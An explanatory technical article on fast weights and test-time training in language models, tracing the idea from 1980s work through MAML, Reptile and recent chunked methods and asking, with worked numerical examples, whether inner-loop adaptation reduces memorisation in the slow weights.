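# Test-time training with fast weights, and what it does to memorisation

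## What are fast weights, and what does memorisation mean here?

Fast weights are neural network parameters that change while the network processes one input and then return to their starting values. Slow weights are learned during training and then stay the same from one input to the next. The idea of giving a network both kinds dates from the 1980s and has returned with test-time training, a family of methods that take a few learning steps on each input at the moment of use. Some of these methods also take the same steps on every training example before the slow weights change. This has raised the hope that slow weights may need to store less if fast weights can hold the details of the current example. How plausible that is depends on what "store" means, and researchers use the word "memorisation" for at least three different things.

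### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters or weights. A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so a model that gave it one chance in four incurs a loss of about 1.39, and a model that was certain of it incurs none. A gradient step works out, for each parameter, which small change would lower the loss, and moves every parameter a little in that direction. With W for the parameters, ℓ for the loss and η for the size of the step (the learning rate):

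W(new) = W(old) − η ∇ℓ(W(old))

Next-token training consists of such steps, over billions or trillions of tokens.

Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer computes three vectors from every token, a query, a key and a value, and adds the key and the value to a store. For each new token, it compares the token's query with every key in the store, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values (Irie and Gershman, 2025, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*). The store keeps every key and value unchanged, but it grows with each token, and so does the computation needed to read it. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) passes each token's vector through two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function in between. It keeps no store of earlier tokens,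 so its size doesn't depend on the length of the text.

An MLP can hold text in another way, though, because a gradient step changes its matrices. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example of a transformer with all its attention layers removed, which predicts each token from only the one before it. Suppose it predicts the second token from the first and is then updated with one gradient step on the loss. The change in the MLPs depends on the first token, so that token now affects the prediction of the third. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the general idea as compression. Ordinary training compresses a huge body of text into weights of fixed size, and the same procedure can compress a single context into a smaller set of weights.

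Changing whole matrices for every input takes a lot of compute and memory. Many methods instead train a LoRA adapter, which keeps the original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the matrix itself. *MemDLM* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a training method for language models that fill in masked words, uses low-rank adapters as fast weights. It starts them at zero for each batch, so an adapter has no effect until the inner loop has run.

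### Two loops, and what survives them

When a model with slow and fast weights receives a document, the inner loop takes one or more gradient steps on the document, or on successive stretches of it, changing only the fast weights. The model then predicts using the slow weights and the adapted fast weights together. When the document ends, the fast weights return to their initial values. During training, an outer loop also measures the loss of the predictions made after adapting and takes a gradient step on the slow weights, which keep that change for the next document.

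The two loops need not minimise the same loss. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the inner loop trains a small network inside a layer to produce a token's value vector from its key vector, an objective known as key-value binding. The outer loop minimises the loss on the actual task, which trains the slow weights to produce keys, values and step sizes that make the inner steps useful later on. Tandon and colleagues use the next-token loss in both loops. The slow weights can include the starting value of the fast weights. In the models of Cai and colleagues, the outer loop learns that starting value, and every reset returns the fast weights to it.

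Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same gradient steps as test-time training, but the changes stay. If a law firm fine-tunes a finished model on its contracts, perhaps in a LoRA adapter, every later user gets a model altered by all of those contracts. An adapter counts as fast weights only if its changes are temporary, whatever its shape. For example, the model could adapt to one contract, answer questions about it, and then reset before the next, so that nothing from the first contract carries over.

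### Where the idea came from

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave every connection in a network a slow weight and a fast weight, which summed to the effective weight. Both took gradient steps on the same error, at different rates, and every fast weight shrank by one per cent after each step. A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs learned 100 random pairs of ten-bit patterns over 1,300 passes. It then learned five new pairs without rehearsing the old ones, which disturbed its memory of them. When Hinton and Plaut retrained the network on only part of the original set, the pairs they had left out also recovered, at first almost as quickly as the rehearsed ones, even when they rehearsed just 10 of the 100.

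This happens because each pair is stored across many connections, so rehearsing some pairs moves the weights back towards their old values, which tends to help the others. For a simpler network without hidden units, Hinton and Plaut calculated that rehearsing 50 of 100 pairs should at first improve an unrehearsed pair about 94 per cent as much as a rehearsed one. The effect doesn't require fast weights. Their advantage was that the repair was temporary, so the five newer pairs came back as the fast weights decayed.

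In this design, the slow weights held all the knowledge by the end of the long first training, because the errors had become so small that decay outweighed the changes they made to the fast weights. No part of the network learned how to use the fast weights. Irie and Gershman make this criticism of the early work generally, and point out that the 1987 model only ran one learning procedure at two speeds.

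In Schmidhuber's *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992), a slow network receives the input and outputs changes to the weights of a fast network, which produces the answer. His companion conference paper, *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991), adds each proposed change to the current fast weight, then squashes the result into a fixed range. The slow network can have one output for each fast weight. It can also use fewer outputs, with one for each unit at either end of a connection, and multiply the two to get the change in that connection's weight. Gradient descent updates only the slow network's weights, by tracing the fast network's errors back through the weight changes that led to them.

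One test in the 1991 paper required remembering where a car was parked. When the driver parked in one of three slots, the slow network received a signal for one time step, followed by random distractions for an unpredictable period. The fast network then had to output the car's location when queried. It learned to do this within 6,000 time steps, using a strong temporary link between the query and the correct slot. Fast weights were attractive partly because a network has far more weights than units, so its weights can hold more short-term information.

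Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, returned to a simple fixed rule. Their network was recurrent, meaning that it takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a vector of activities, the hidden state h. A matrix A of fast weights fades a little at each step and takes on an imprint of the current state:

A(t) = λ A(t−1) + η h(t) h(t)ᵀ

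They mostly used a decay λ of 0.95 and a rate η of 0.5, and trained the slow weights by gradient descent. Multiplying A by the current state gives a sum of all earlier states, each weighted by its similarity to the current one and by its age. That is a form of attention, which is where the paper's title comes from. (The paper also uses the phrase "inner loop", but for a few rounds in which the hidden state settles, with no gradient steps.)

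The recall test gave the network a string such as c9k8j3f1 and then the letter c, and the network had to answer 9. With 20 recurrent units, the fast-weight network got 1.81 per cent of the strings wrong, while an LSTM, a standard recurrent design, got 60.81 per cent wrong. With 100 units neither made any errors, so the fast weights helped when the network had little other memory.

Irie and Gershman explain how closely fast weights are related to transformers. If an attention layer drops the softmax, the step that turns scores into sharply differing weights, a fixed-size matrix can exactly replace its growing store of keys and values. Each token adds the product of its value and key to the matrix, and the layer uses the query to read from it. They conclude that without the softmax, even an endlessly growing store is no more powerful than the matrix. Much of attention's advantage over fast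 weights therefore comes from how sharply it retrieves.

Test-time training was developed for a different problem, that image classifiers fail when test images differ from training images. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) updated the lower layers of a classifier on each test image. Because the image had no label, the network was trained to predict whether it had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The network took ten gradient steps on randomly altered copies of the image, classified it, and then discarded the update. An online variant took one step per image and kept the update, so its parameters were not fast weights by the definition used here. On video frames from seven classes, a plain classifier averaged 41.4 per cent accuracy. Training on rotations as well, with no updates at test time, raised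 this to 42.4 per cent, and adding the updates raised it to 45.2 per cent. The online variant reached 45.4 per cent.

That method trained the classifier on both tasks together in the usual way, with no outer loop to prepare it for the ten steps. Dynamic evaluation, an older technique that takes gradient steps on text already read, also lacks an outer loop. The outer loop came from meta-learning, the study of how to train a model so that it adapts well, whose best-known algorithm is MAML. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in an earlier paper also titled *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, combined meta-learning with test-time training. They ran the inner loop on every training example as if it were a test example, and trained everything else on the resulting loss.

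### Three kinds of memorisation

Imagine a forty-page inspection report on a road bridge. The engineer who examined the north pier is named only once, on page 3. The report grades each part of the bridge from 1 to 5, using the convention of the county that commissioned the report. It ends with a liability notice that also appears word for word in the model's training data.

The model needs context memorisation to give the engineer's name on page 40. Attention can provide it because the keys and values from page 3 are still in the store. Fast weights can also provide it if the inner loop took gradient steps on that page. Clearing the store and resetting the fast weights removes the name.

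The grades can lead to task memorisation. Suppose 1 means "sound" in some counties and "close the bridge" in others. Every report opens with a few worked examples, and the model should infer the convention from them and grade the remaining parts. But the letterhead names the county. If the training reports come from thirty counties, the slow weights can store all thirty conventions, and the model can pick the right one from the letterhead without using the worked examples. The training loss will be low, but the model will fail on a report from a thirty-first county.

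*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) describes this trap for a task in which a model must judge how far an object has turned from its standard position. It defines complete memorisation as the case where the prediction, given the slow weights and the test input, is statistically independent of the task's examples. This can happen only when the input identifies the task, so a stored table of counties would not help if the letterheads were blank.

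Training-data memorisation of the liability notice would mean that the model, given the notice's first sentence but not the rest of the report, continues it word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which a passage is discoverably memorised if the model reproduces it exactly when given the text that preceded it in training. A stricter notion also considers how many training documents contain the passage, since reciting a notice that thousands of reports share is less remarkable than reciting a paragraph from one.

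Word-for-word output is not enough to establish this kind of memorisation. A model can repeat a notice in its prompt whether or not it ever trained on it, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that the same failure arises in realistic tests. It proposes measuring how probable the model finds comparable text from outside the training data, and counting a passage as extracted only if its probability clears a threshold set by that comparison. Generalisation can also produce correct output. A model that gives the right value of 2 to the power of 100 may have seen the answer or worked it out, so *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) counts only what general ability does not account for.

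One of these kinds of memorisation can change without the others changing. A model with more fast weights may hold more names from the bridge report, while its slow weights reproduce the liability notice exactly as before. A model retrained without the notice can still find the engineer on page 3. Thirty grading conventions take up little room, so slow weights can hold them all without any training sentence being recoverable. If the fast weights contain the worked examples in full but the predictions depend on the letterhead, the model has memorised both the context and the task.

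One kind of memorisation may affect another, because the outer loop changes the slow weights using a loss that already reflects what the fast weights hold. Pei and colleagues suggest that fast weights may leave the base model under less pressure to "memorize local context purely in token space". This applies to the engineer's name, but doesn't settle what happens to the liability notice. To test what the slow weights have kept, an experimenter must first reset the fast weights, because if the inner loop has just taken gradient steps on the notice, a perfect recitation may come from the fast weights.

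## How is a model trained with an inner loop on every example?

With an inner loop, the slow weights change in response to the errors that remain after the model has adapted to an example. One training step runs as follows:

1. Pick an example and set the fast weights φ to their starting value, which is either zero or a value that earlier training steps have learned.
2. Take K gradient steps on an inner loss. These change φ and leave the slow weights θ as they are.
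3. Compute the outer loss from the predictions that θ and the adapted φ make together.
4. Take one gradient step on θ to lower the outer loss. A learned starting value for φ counts as part of θ, so it changes here too.
5. Discard the adapted φ and go back to step 1 with a new example.

Write ℓ for the inner loss, L for the outer loss, and η and β for the two learning rates. The inner loop computes, for k from 1 to K,

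φ(k) = φ(k−1) − η ∇ℓ(θ, φ(k−1)), with the gradient taken over φ only.

The outer loop looks for the θ that minimises the average of L(θ, φ(K)) over all examples, by repeating

θ ← θ − β ∇L(θ, φ(K)), with the gradient taken over θ.

The outer loss depends on the slow weights θ in two ways. They are used directly in the prediction, and they also affect the inner gradients and therefore the inner loop's result, φ(K). The exact outer gradient includes both dependencies. The first-order approximation treats φ(K) as a constant, so it includes only the direct one.

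Suppose a model outputs a single number, θ + φ, the target is y, and both loops use the loss ½(θ + φ − y)². Suppose also that θ is 4 above y, φ starts at 0, and the inner learning rate is 0.5. The gradient with respect to φ equals the error, 4, so one inner step sets φ to −2. This halves the error to 2 and reduces the loss from 8 to 2.

Without an inner loop, the gradient for θ would be 4. With the inner loop, the first-order gradient is 2, which is the error that remains after the inner step. The exact gradient also accounts for how φ depends on θ. Since φ = −0.5(θ − y), the error after adapting is 0.5(θ − y) and the outer loss is ⅛(θ − y)². The gradient of this loss is ¼(θ − y), or 1. Lowering θ reduces the loss less than the first-order gradient implies, because the inner step would then make a smaller correction.

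With an outer learning rate of 0.1, θ falls by 0.2 using the first-order gradient and by 0.1 using the exact gradient, compared with 0.4 without an inner loop. The φ of −2 is then discarded. If the same example comes up again, the model starts with an error of 3.8 or 3.9, even though the inner step had reduced it to 2. A second inner step would have reduced the error to 1, the first-order outer gradient to 1 and the exact one to 0.25.

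### MAML and gradients of gradients

MAML, the meta-learning algorithm from which much of this work descends, comes from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It trains on a collection of tasks. For each task i, it copies all the model's parameters, takes one or more gradient steps on the copy using a few examples, and then tests the copy on new examples from the same task. With one inner step at rate α,

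θ′(i) = θ − α ∇ℓ(i)(θ),

and the outer loop minimises the sum of the test losses L(i)(θ′(i)) over the tasks. The slow weights are the starting point, and the adapted copy holds the fast weights. The single-number model has the same structure, because adding a φ that starts at zero amounts to copying θ and changing the copy.

In one MAML experiment, every task was a sine wave with its own height and phase, and the network saw 5, 10 or 20 points before predicting the whole curve. An ordinary network trained on all the waves together adapted badly to a new one, because different waves had contradictory outputs for the same input. The MAML network adapted in a few steps. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it continued the wave into the other half.

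*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) explains this with a version in which the phases cover the full cycle. The average of all the waves is then zero everywhere, so a network that can't adapt does best by always predicting zero. A network trained with MAML also predicts roughly zero before it has seen any points, but its internal features allow it to fit any of the waves after a few gradient steps. Two sets of slow weights can therefore give the same predictions before adapting and very different ones afterwards.

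Computing the exact outer gradient in MAML requires differentiating through the inner gradient steps. Each inner step multiplies the outer gradient by I − αH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss, which measures how the inner gradient changes as the parameters change. In the single-number model, H is 1 and α is 0.5, so the factor is 0.5, and it turns the first-order gradient of 2 into the exact gradient of 1. Software can apply these factors without constructing H, but this takes an additional backward pass through the network.

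First-order MAML leaves the factors out. Finn and colleagues compared it with full MAML on MiniImagenet, where a network must distinguish five unfamiliar classes of image. First-order MAML got 48.07 per cent right with one example per class and 63.15 per cent with five, while full MAML got 48.70 and 63.11 per cent. Both gaps are well within the margins of error, and dropping the extra pass made the network computation about a third faster. Plain fine-tuning reached only 28.86 and 49.79 per cent, so nearly all of the benefit came from computing the outer gradient after adapting.

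Networks built from the common ReLU nonlinearity may be almost linear locally, which would make the second derivatives small. A small inner learning rate also reduces their effect. At a rate of 0.01, the factor in the single-number model would be 0.99. The approximation may be worse over a long document with a hundred inner steps, because the factors multiply.

Nichol and colleagues worked out what the second derivatives contribute. Let g1 and H1 be the gradient and second derivatives on the inner batch, and g2 and H2 those on the outer batch, all measured before adapting. For one small inner step, the outer gradients are approximately

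- first-order MAML: g2 − α H2 g1
- full MAML: g2 − α H2 g1 − α H1 g2

The term H2 g1 appears because the inner step moves the point where the outer gradient is measured, and H1 g2 appears because changing θ also changes the inner step. The two terms are equal when averaged over many batches. Both push θ towards values where different batches from the same task have gradients pointing the same way, so that a step on one batch also lowers the loss on another. Full MAML therefore applies this pressure twice as strongly as the first-order version. In the single-number model, the first-order gradient is 4 − 2 = 2. The full gradient is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, where the final 1 is a term that the small-step formula ignores.

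### Methods that keep part of the fast change

Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced in the same paper, has no separate outer loss. It picks a task, takes k ordinary gradient steps to get from θ to some θ̃, and moves the starting point part of the way there:

θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ)

With a single inner step, Reptile is ordinary training at a lower learning rate. In the single-number model, the step is −2, which at an inner rate of 0.5 corresponds to a gradient of 4, the same as with no inner loop. With two steps, the total change is −3, which corresponds to a gradient of 6. This is the sum of the ordinary gradient, 4, measured before adapting, and the first-order MAML gradient, 2, measured after one step. Reptile therefore mixes ordinary training with first-order MAML. Relative to the ordinary gradient, its pressure towards agreement between batches is half that of first-order MAML and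 a quarter that of full MAML.

*Lookahead Optimizer* (Zhang, Lucas and colleagues, 2019) applied almost the same update to ordinary training. A fast copy of the weights takes k steps on successive batches, the slow weights move a fraction of the way towards it, and the copy restarts from the new slow weights. For the ImageNet image collection, the fast copy took five steps and the slow weights moved halfway towards it.

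Lookahead draws all its batches from the same training set, rather than from separate tasks, to smooth out the zigzags of ordinary gradient descent. The finished model uses only the slow weights. After 50 passes through ImageNet, a model trained with Lookahead reached 75.13 per cent accuracy, against 74.43 per cent with the standard optimiser. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the final accuracies were almost identical, at 95.27 and 95.23 per cent.

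Reptile and Lookahead both reset their fast weights, but first they move part of the fast change into the slow weights. If the fast change in the single-number model is −2 and the fraction is one half, θ keeps −1 permanently. MAML and the five steps above discard the fast change, so θ changes only through the outer gradient. This difference matters for any claim that temporary weights absorb details so that the lasting weights don't have to, because Reptile and Lookahead copy some of those details into the lasting weights by design. Discarding the fast change avoids this direct copying, but the outer gradient comes from the same example and can still carry details into θ.

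### What the inner loop trains on

In MAML, every task gets its own adapted copy of the model. A language model could instead run one inner loop for a whole batch of documents. This is simpler, but the fast weights then hold a blend of the documents. If the batch contains the bridge report and a recipe, the step that stores the engineer's name also changes the predictions for the recipe. The larger the batch, the less each document influences the shared step. Pei and colleagues write that their inner loop runs on a batch, and also that the details it gathers are specific to a sample. They trained with two sequences per device, so any blend would have been small.

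A training sequence can also contain several documents, and the fast weights should then reset at each boundary between them. Resets slowed training on the software Tandon and colleagues used, so they discarded every document shorter than 8,000 tokens, the sequence length in their first stage of training.

The inner loss can use the same tokens as the outer loss, earlier tokens, or a different objective. MemDLM, the method of Pei and colleagues, mostly uses the same tokens. Its inner loop starts from a passage with some words already masked and takes two steps. The first step masks more words and trains the fast weights to restore them. The second trains the fast weights to fill the gaps in the original masked passage. The outer loss then measures how well the model predicts those same missing words from the same masked passage, so a gradient step on the answers has already updated the fast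 weights.

A low outer loss in this set-up doesn't show that the adaptation would help with any other text. Test time also differs from training in what the inner loop can learn from. During training, MemDLM hides words only in the response, so the inner loop learns from the response. When a user asks a question, there is no response yet, so the inner loop, if it runs at all, has to learn from the prompt.

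Tandon and colleagues use earlier tokens. If W(t) is the state of the fast weights after token t, and ℓ(t) is the loss on predicting token t, their outer loss for a text of T tokens is

L = (1/T) [ℓ(1)(W(0)) + ℓ(2)(W(1)) + … + ℓ(T)(W(T−1))]

The model predicts each token with fast weights that the inner loop has updated only on earlier tokens. The inner loop then takes a training step on that token. The outer loop trains the fast weights' starting state, W(0), with exact gradients.

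The outer loss now falls only when a change learned from one token reduces the error on a later one. Suppose, in the single-number model, that an earlier token has an error of 4 and causes a step of −2. If the next token's error is 3, the step reduces it to 1. If the error is 1, the step changes it to −1, which is just as large, and if it is −1, the step makes it worse, at −3.

For image recognition, Sun and colleagues (2023) use a different inner-loop objective. They divide an image into patches and train the fast weights to reconstruct each patch from an altered version of it. The outer loss measures whether the model then names the object in the image correctly. The outer loop trains the slow weights, which determine both how the patches are altered and how the reconstruction is read out, so it in effect learns the task that the inner loop trains on.

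The model doesn't use these design weights directly to name the object, so they affect the outer loss only through the inner gradients. A first-order approximation would therefore give them a gradient of zero, and training would never change them. The same is true of the slow weights that produce the value vectors in key-value binding. Gradients of gradients made little difference in MAML's image tests, but they are necessary for learning an inner objective.

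### Which weights adapt

MAML adapts every parameter, but few language models do. MemDLM puts its adapters on the MLP layers in the last tenth of the network. Tandon and colleagues adapt the MLP layers in the last quarter, because changing the attention or normalisation layers in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. They also gave each adapted block a second MLP that the inner loop doesn't update, in case the inner steps overwrote what the model had learned in training. To keep the total number of parameters the same, they made all the MLPs in the network narrower.

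The choice of layers to adapt also affects how much compute the inner loop needs. Gradients must be backpropagated from the loss at the top of the network to the lowest layer that adapts, so adapting only the upper layers avoids most of the backward pass. The starting values depend on the form of the fast weights. An adapter made of two thin matrices should start with one matrix at zero and the other non-zero, so that their product is zero. If both were zero, neither would receive a gradient, and the inner loop could not update them.

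### Why training this way is expensive

*Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (Melis, 2022) describes almost exactly this kind of model, in which the fast weights would be computed from the slow ones by gradient steps on the preceding text. Melis left the fast weights out of training, citing the "practical difficulties" of per-example inner updates in batches, and instead ran the inner steps only at test time. These steps still reduced perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 55.0 to 38.0 on WikiText-2, a collection of articles.

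One difficulty is that each example needs its own copy of the fast weights. Graphics processors are efficient at multiplying one shared matrix by a large stack of inputs, as in ordinary batch training, but here each example has adapted its own matrix. For a batch of 32 and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the copies contain 537 million numbers. Rank-8 adapters reduce this to about two million, which is one reason so many methods adapt only a small subset of the weights.

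A second difficulty is that inner steps have to run in order, since each starts from the weights the last one produced. As Sun and colleagues note, taking T steps over the whole input makes the inner loop T times slower. They instead divide the input into T portions and take one step on each, which takes about as much computation as a single step on the whole input. Tandon and colleagues do the same with text, in chunks of about 1,000 tokens, so a context of 128,000 tokens needs 128 inner steps. Each step averages over many tokens, which limits the damage a single unusual token could do to the weights.

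The outer gradient traces the effect of the starting value through every inner step, so computing it also requires the fast weights as they stood after each step. In a 760-million-parameter model from Tandon and colleagues, the adapted layers hold 88 million numbers. Keeping 128 versions of them would take over 11 billion numbers for one sequence, about fifteen times the size of the model. The team instead uses checkpointing through time, which saves the fast weights at selected points in the text and recomputes the states in between when the backward pass needs them. This saves memory but takes more time, and the recomputation grows with the logarithm of the context length. A first-order method such as MemDLM avoids the problem because its outer gradient never goes back through the inner steps.

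Clark, Guu and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models*, reduced all three costs by placing a small adaptable layer on top of the transformer, above the last attention layer. The fast weights start as a copy of the layer's slow weights. The method relies on the fact that one token's gradient for a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's input v and the gradient g at its output. For a new token with input v′, the output after adapting to all earlier tokens i is therefore

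v′W − α Σ (v′·v(i)) g(i)

This is attention without the softmax, with the earlier inputs as keys and the earlier error signals as values. The layer corrects its output in the directions that would have helped at similar points earlier in the text. It stores two vectors per token instead of a matrix, and it can process all the tokens of a training document at once. Exact outer gradients take little compute too, so Clark and colleagues use them. Clark and colleagues also learn a separate step size for each matrix.

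The speed comes from measuring every inner gradient at the starting weights, so no token's gradient reflects the corrections from earlier tokens. In the single-number model, suppose three consecutive tokens have the same target. Steps taken in order reduce the error from 4 to 2, then 1, then 0.5. Adding three gradients measured at the start would take it from 4 to −2. Averaging them, as Tandon and colleagues do within a chunk, would reduce it only to 2. A learned step size can prevent the overshoot, but it can't recover the information that the later gradients would have contained if they had been measured in order.

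Another drawback of chunks is that fast weights updated only at the end of a chunk can't carry information from its first sentence to its last. Tandon and colleagues carry it with attention over the most recent 8,000 tokens, a window that must be at least as long as the chunk. They found that larger chunks gave worse predictions, while chunks under 1,000 tokens made poor use of the hardware and destabilised training.

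### Closed-form chunk updates

Many inner loops extend plain gradient descent, for example with momentum, a running total of past gradients that keeps the weights moving in a consistent direction, and decay, which shrinks old weights a little at each token. The slow weights can set the step size, momentum and decay separately for each token, so that an important name changes the fast weights more than a comma does. LaCT, an earlier system for training on large chunks, gains speed by averaging the momentum settings across each chunk and updating the fast weights once per chunk.

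*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026), published in August, introduced E²-TTT, which keeps the separate settings and still updates once per chunk. It starts from a rule for each token t, where G(t) is the downhill direction (the negative gradient), M is the momentum, and η(t), β(t) and γ(t) are the step size, momentum factor and decay factor:

M(t) = β(t) M(t−1) + η(t) G(t)

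W(t) = γ(t) W(t−1) + M(t)

As in other chunked methods, all the gradients come from the weights at the start of the chunk, so they don't depend on one another. The three settings are single numbers that don't depend on the fast weights. The method can therefore calculate in advance how much of each token's gradient will remain at the end of the chunk, and get the final weights from one weighted sum.

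For example, suppose a chunk of two tokens starts with W = 1 and M = 0, with step sizes of 1, a momentum factor of 0.5 and a decay factor of 0.9. The two downhill directions are 2 and 1. Updating token by token gives a momentum of 2 and a weight of 2.9 after the first token, then a momentum of 2 and a weight of 4.61 after the second. The closed form gives the same final weight without storing the one in between. It multiplies the starting weight by 0.81, because that weight decays twice. It multiplies the first direction by 1.4, of which 0.9 is what remains after one decay and 0.5 is what momentum carries into the second step. The second direction is multiplied by 1, so the total is 0.81 + 2.8 + 1 = 4.61.

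With real matrices and chunks of 512 tokens, the closed form matched the token-by-token calculation to within two parts in a million over 65,536 tokens. Both use gradients measured at the start of each chunk, so the closed form doesn't restore what is lost by keeping them fixed within the chunk. Like Tandon and colleagues' method, E²-TTT needs a window of attention to connect tokens within a chunk.

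The separate settings appear to matter most for recalling details from long texts. The largest E²-TTT models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens. In one test, models had to find a passkey hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens. The better of two E²-TTT versions found it 93.6 per cent of the time, while LaCT found it 3.0 per cent of the time. When the experimenters replaced the momentum and decay settings with averages for each chunk, ordinary language modelling hardly changed, but passkey accuracy at 8,000 tokens fell from 95.4 to 6.8 per cent, no better than with windowed attention alone.

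But averaging can't be the whole explanation. LaCT's own update rule also averages momentum, yet in the same architecture it scored 99.8 per cent at 2,000 tokens, where the model with averaged settings scored only 25.2 per cent. LaCT's rule failed only on longer texts, falling to 51.6 per cent at 8,000 tokens and to zero at 16,000. On three tests of extracting facts from real documents, the better E²-TTT model averaged 43.6 per cent, compared with 36.7 for LaCT and 53.3 for a transformer with full attention.

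## Why might the inner loop leave the base model less to store?

The less wrong the model is, the less a gradient step changes the slow weights. For next-token prediction, the gradient on the score of the right token is that token's probability minus one. Suppose the bridge report is in the training data, and nothing before page 3 reveals the engineer's name. If the model gives the name a probability of 0.1, the gradient has size 0.9, and in ordinary training all of it goes into updating the slow weights. If the fast weights have already taken a few steps on the page, the probability may have reached 0.9 by the time the outer loop measures the loss. The gradient for updating the slow weights then has size only 0.1, and the next reset erases the name from the fast weights.

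Over millions of examples, the inner loop could lead the two sets of weights to learn different things. The fast weights would learn the details of each example and then lose them, while the slow weights would learn mostly from the errors that remain after adapting. If a few gradient steps are enough to learn a detail, storing it in the slow weights would do little to reduce those errors. This could happen without anyone labelling details to forget or adding a penalty for storing them.

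Pei and colleagues make the argument more cautiously for MemDLM, writing that the outer gradients "may place less pressure" on the base model to hold local context in attention. They describe this as consistent with MemDLM's faster training and better scores, but they infer the lower pressure from those results and don't measure it.

### Absorbing every error equally

A small example shows what the argument needs. The numbers come from arithmetic on the update rules, with no experiment behind them. A training example produces an error of 4 in a direction shared by all examples, such as a grammatical rule the model hasn't learned. It also produces an error of 2 in a direction peculiar to this example, such as the engineer's name. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, so each gradient equals its error. One inner step at a rate of 0.9 removes nine-tenths of any error that the fast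 weights can reach. The slow weights then receive these first-order gradients:

| Directions the fast weights reach | Shared gradient | Peculiar gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary training) | 4 | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 to 1 |
| Peculiar only | 4 | 0.2 | 20 to 1 |
| Shared only | 0.4 | 2 | 1 to 5 |

When the fast weights act on both directions, both gradients shrink tenfold, as if the outer learning rate were ten times lower. Suppose there are 100 examples, each with an individual error as well as a shared one, and the outer learning rate is 0.1. One ordinary pass corrects the shared error 100 times, which almost eliminates it, and corrects each individual error once, reducing it by 10 per cent. With the inner loop, one pass leaves over a third of the shared error and reduces each individual error by 1 per cent. After ten passes with the inner loop, the shared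 error is almost gone and each individual error is down by 9.6 per cent, nearly the same result as one ordinary pass.

Comparing the two models after equal numbers of steps could therefore show less memorisation with the inner loop, even though a lower learning rate would have had the same effect.

The optimiser may cancel even that difference. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size. If every gradient is ten times smaller, so is that measure, and the steps stay about the same. Pei and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, in MemDLM's outer loop. *FOCUSFT* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) also uses AdamW, in a related method of fine-tuning left-to-right language models on long texts.

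The argument works if the fast weights can reduce error only in the peculiar direction. One pass then almost eliminates the shared error, as in ordinary training, but reduces each peculiar error by 1 per cent instead of 10. The inner loop therefore leaves the slow weights less to store only if the fast weights absorb more of the peculiar error than of the shared error. If they absorb mainly the shared error, the inner loop makes things worse, because most of the remaining gradient comes from the peculiar detail.

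Adam can also weaken selective absorption, because it divides each parameter's step by a running measure of that parameter's gradient size. If a parameter served only peculiar details, making all its gradients ten times smaller would barely change its steps. The inner loop still reduces the effect of peculiar details on parameters that also receive shared gradients, because the shared gradients keep the running measure high.

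The inner loop can't pick out the direction peculiar to an example by itself, because it works on only that example and has no record of what the others have in common. Selectivity would have to come from the design. Adapters in the upper layers may correct some kinds of error more easily than others. A low-rank adapter can hold only a few directions, but gradient descent tends to fill it with the steepest ones, whether or not other examples share them. Averaging gradients over 1,000 tokens, as Tandon and colleagues do, favours features found throughout the chunk, such as its subject, over a name that appears once.

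### What the outer loop rewards

The inner loop also changes what the outer loop optimises. Suppose both loops use the same loss L on the same batch, and the fast weights are a copy of the slow weights θ that takes one small step at rate η. The first-order outer gradient is the ordinary gradient measured after that step. A Taylor expansion gives

∇L(θ − η∇L(θ)) ≈ ∇L(θ) − η H∇L(θ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Since H∇L is the gradient of ½|∇L|², the right-hand side is the gradient of

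L − (η/2) |∇L|²

The same derivation works for separate adapters, except that |∇L|² then includes only the gradient over the fast weights.

The quantity |∇L|² measures how steep the loss is, and one small step lowers the loss by about η|∇L|². Training therefore favours slow weights that adapt easily. Suppose two settings of the slow weights both have a loss of 8, but |∇L|² is 16 for the first and 4 for the second. At an inner rate of 0.1, one step takes their losses to about 6.4 and 7.6. Training with the exact outer gradient favours the first setting by this full difference, and training with the first-order gradient favours it by half as much.

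This gives the offloading argument some extra support. If the loss on an example is steep, the slow weights haven't fitted the example, but a short step would reduce the loss a lot. The outer loop therefore penalises unfitted details less when the fast weights can learn them quickly. It doesn't remove details that the slow weights already store, though, because once the slow weights fit an example perfectly, its gradient is zero and the extra term has no effect either.

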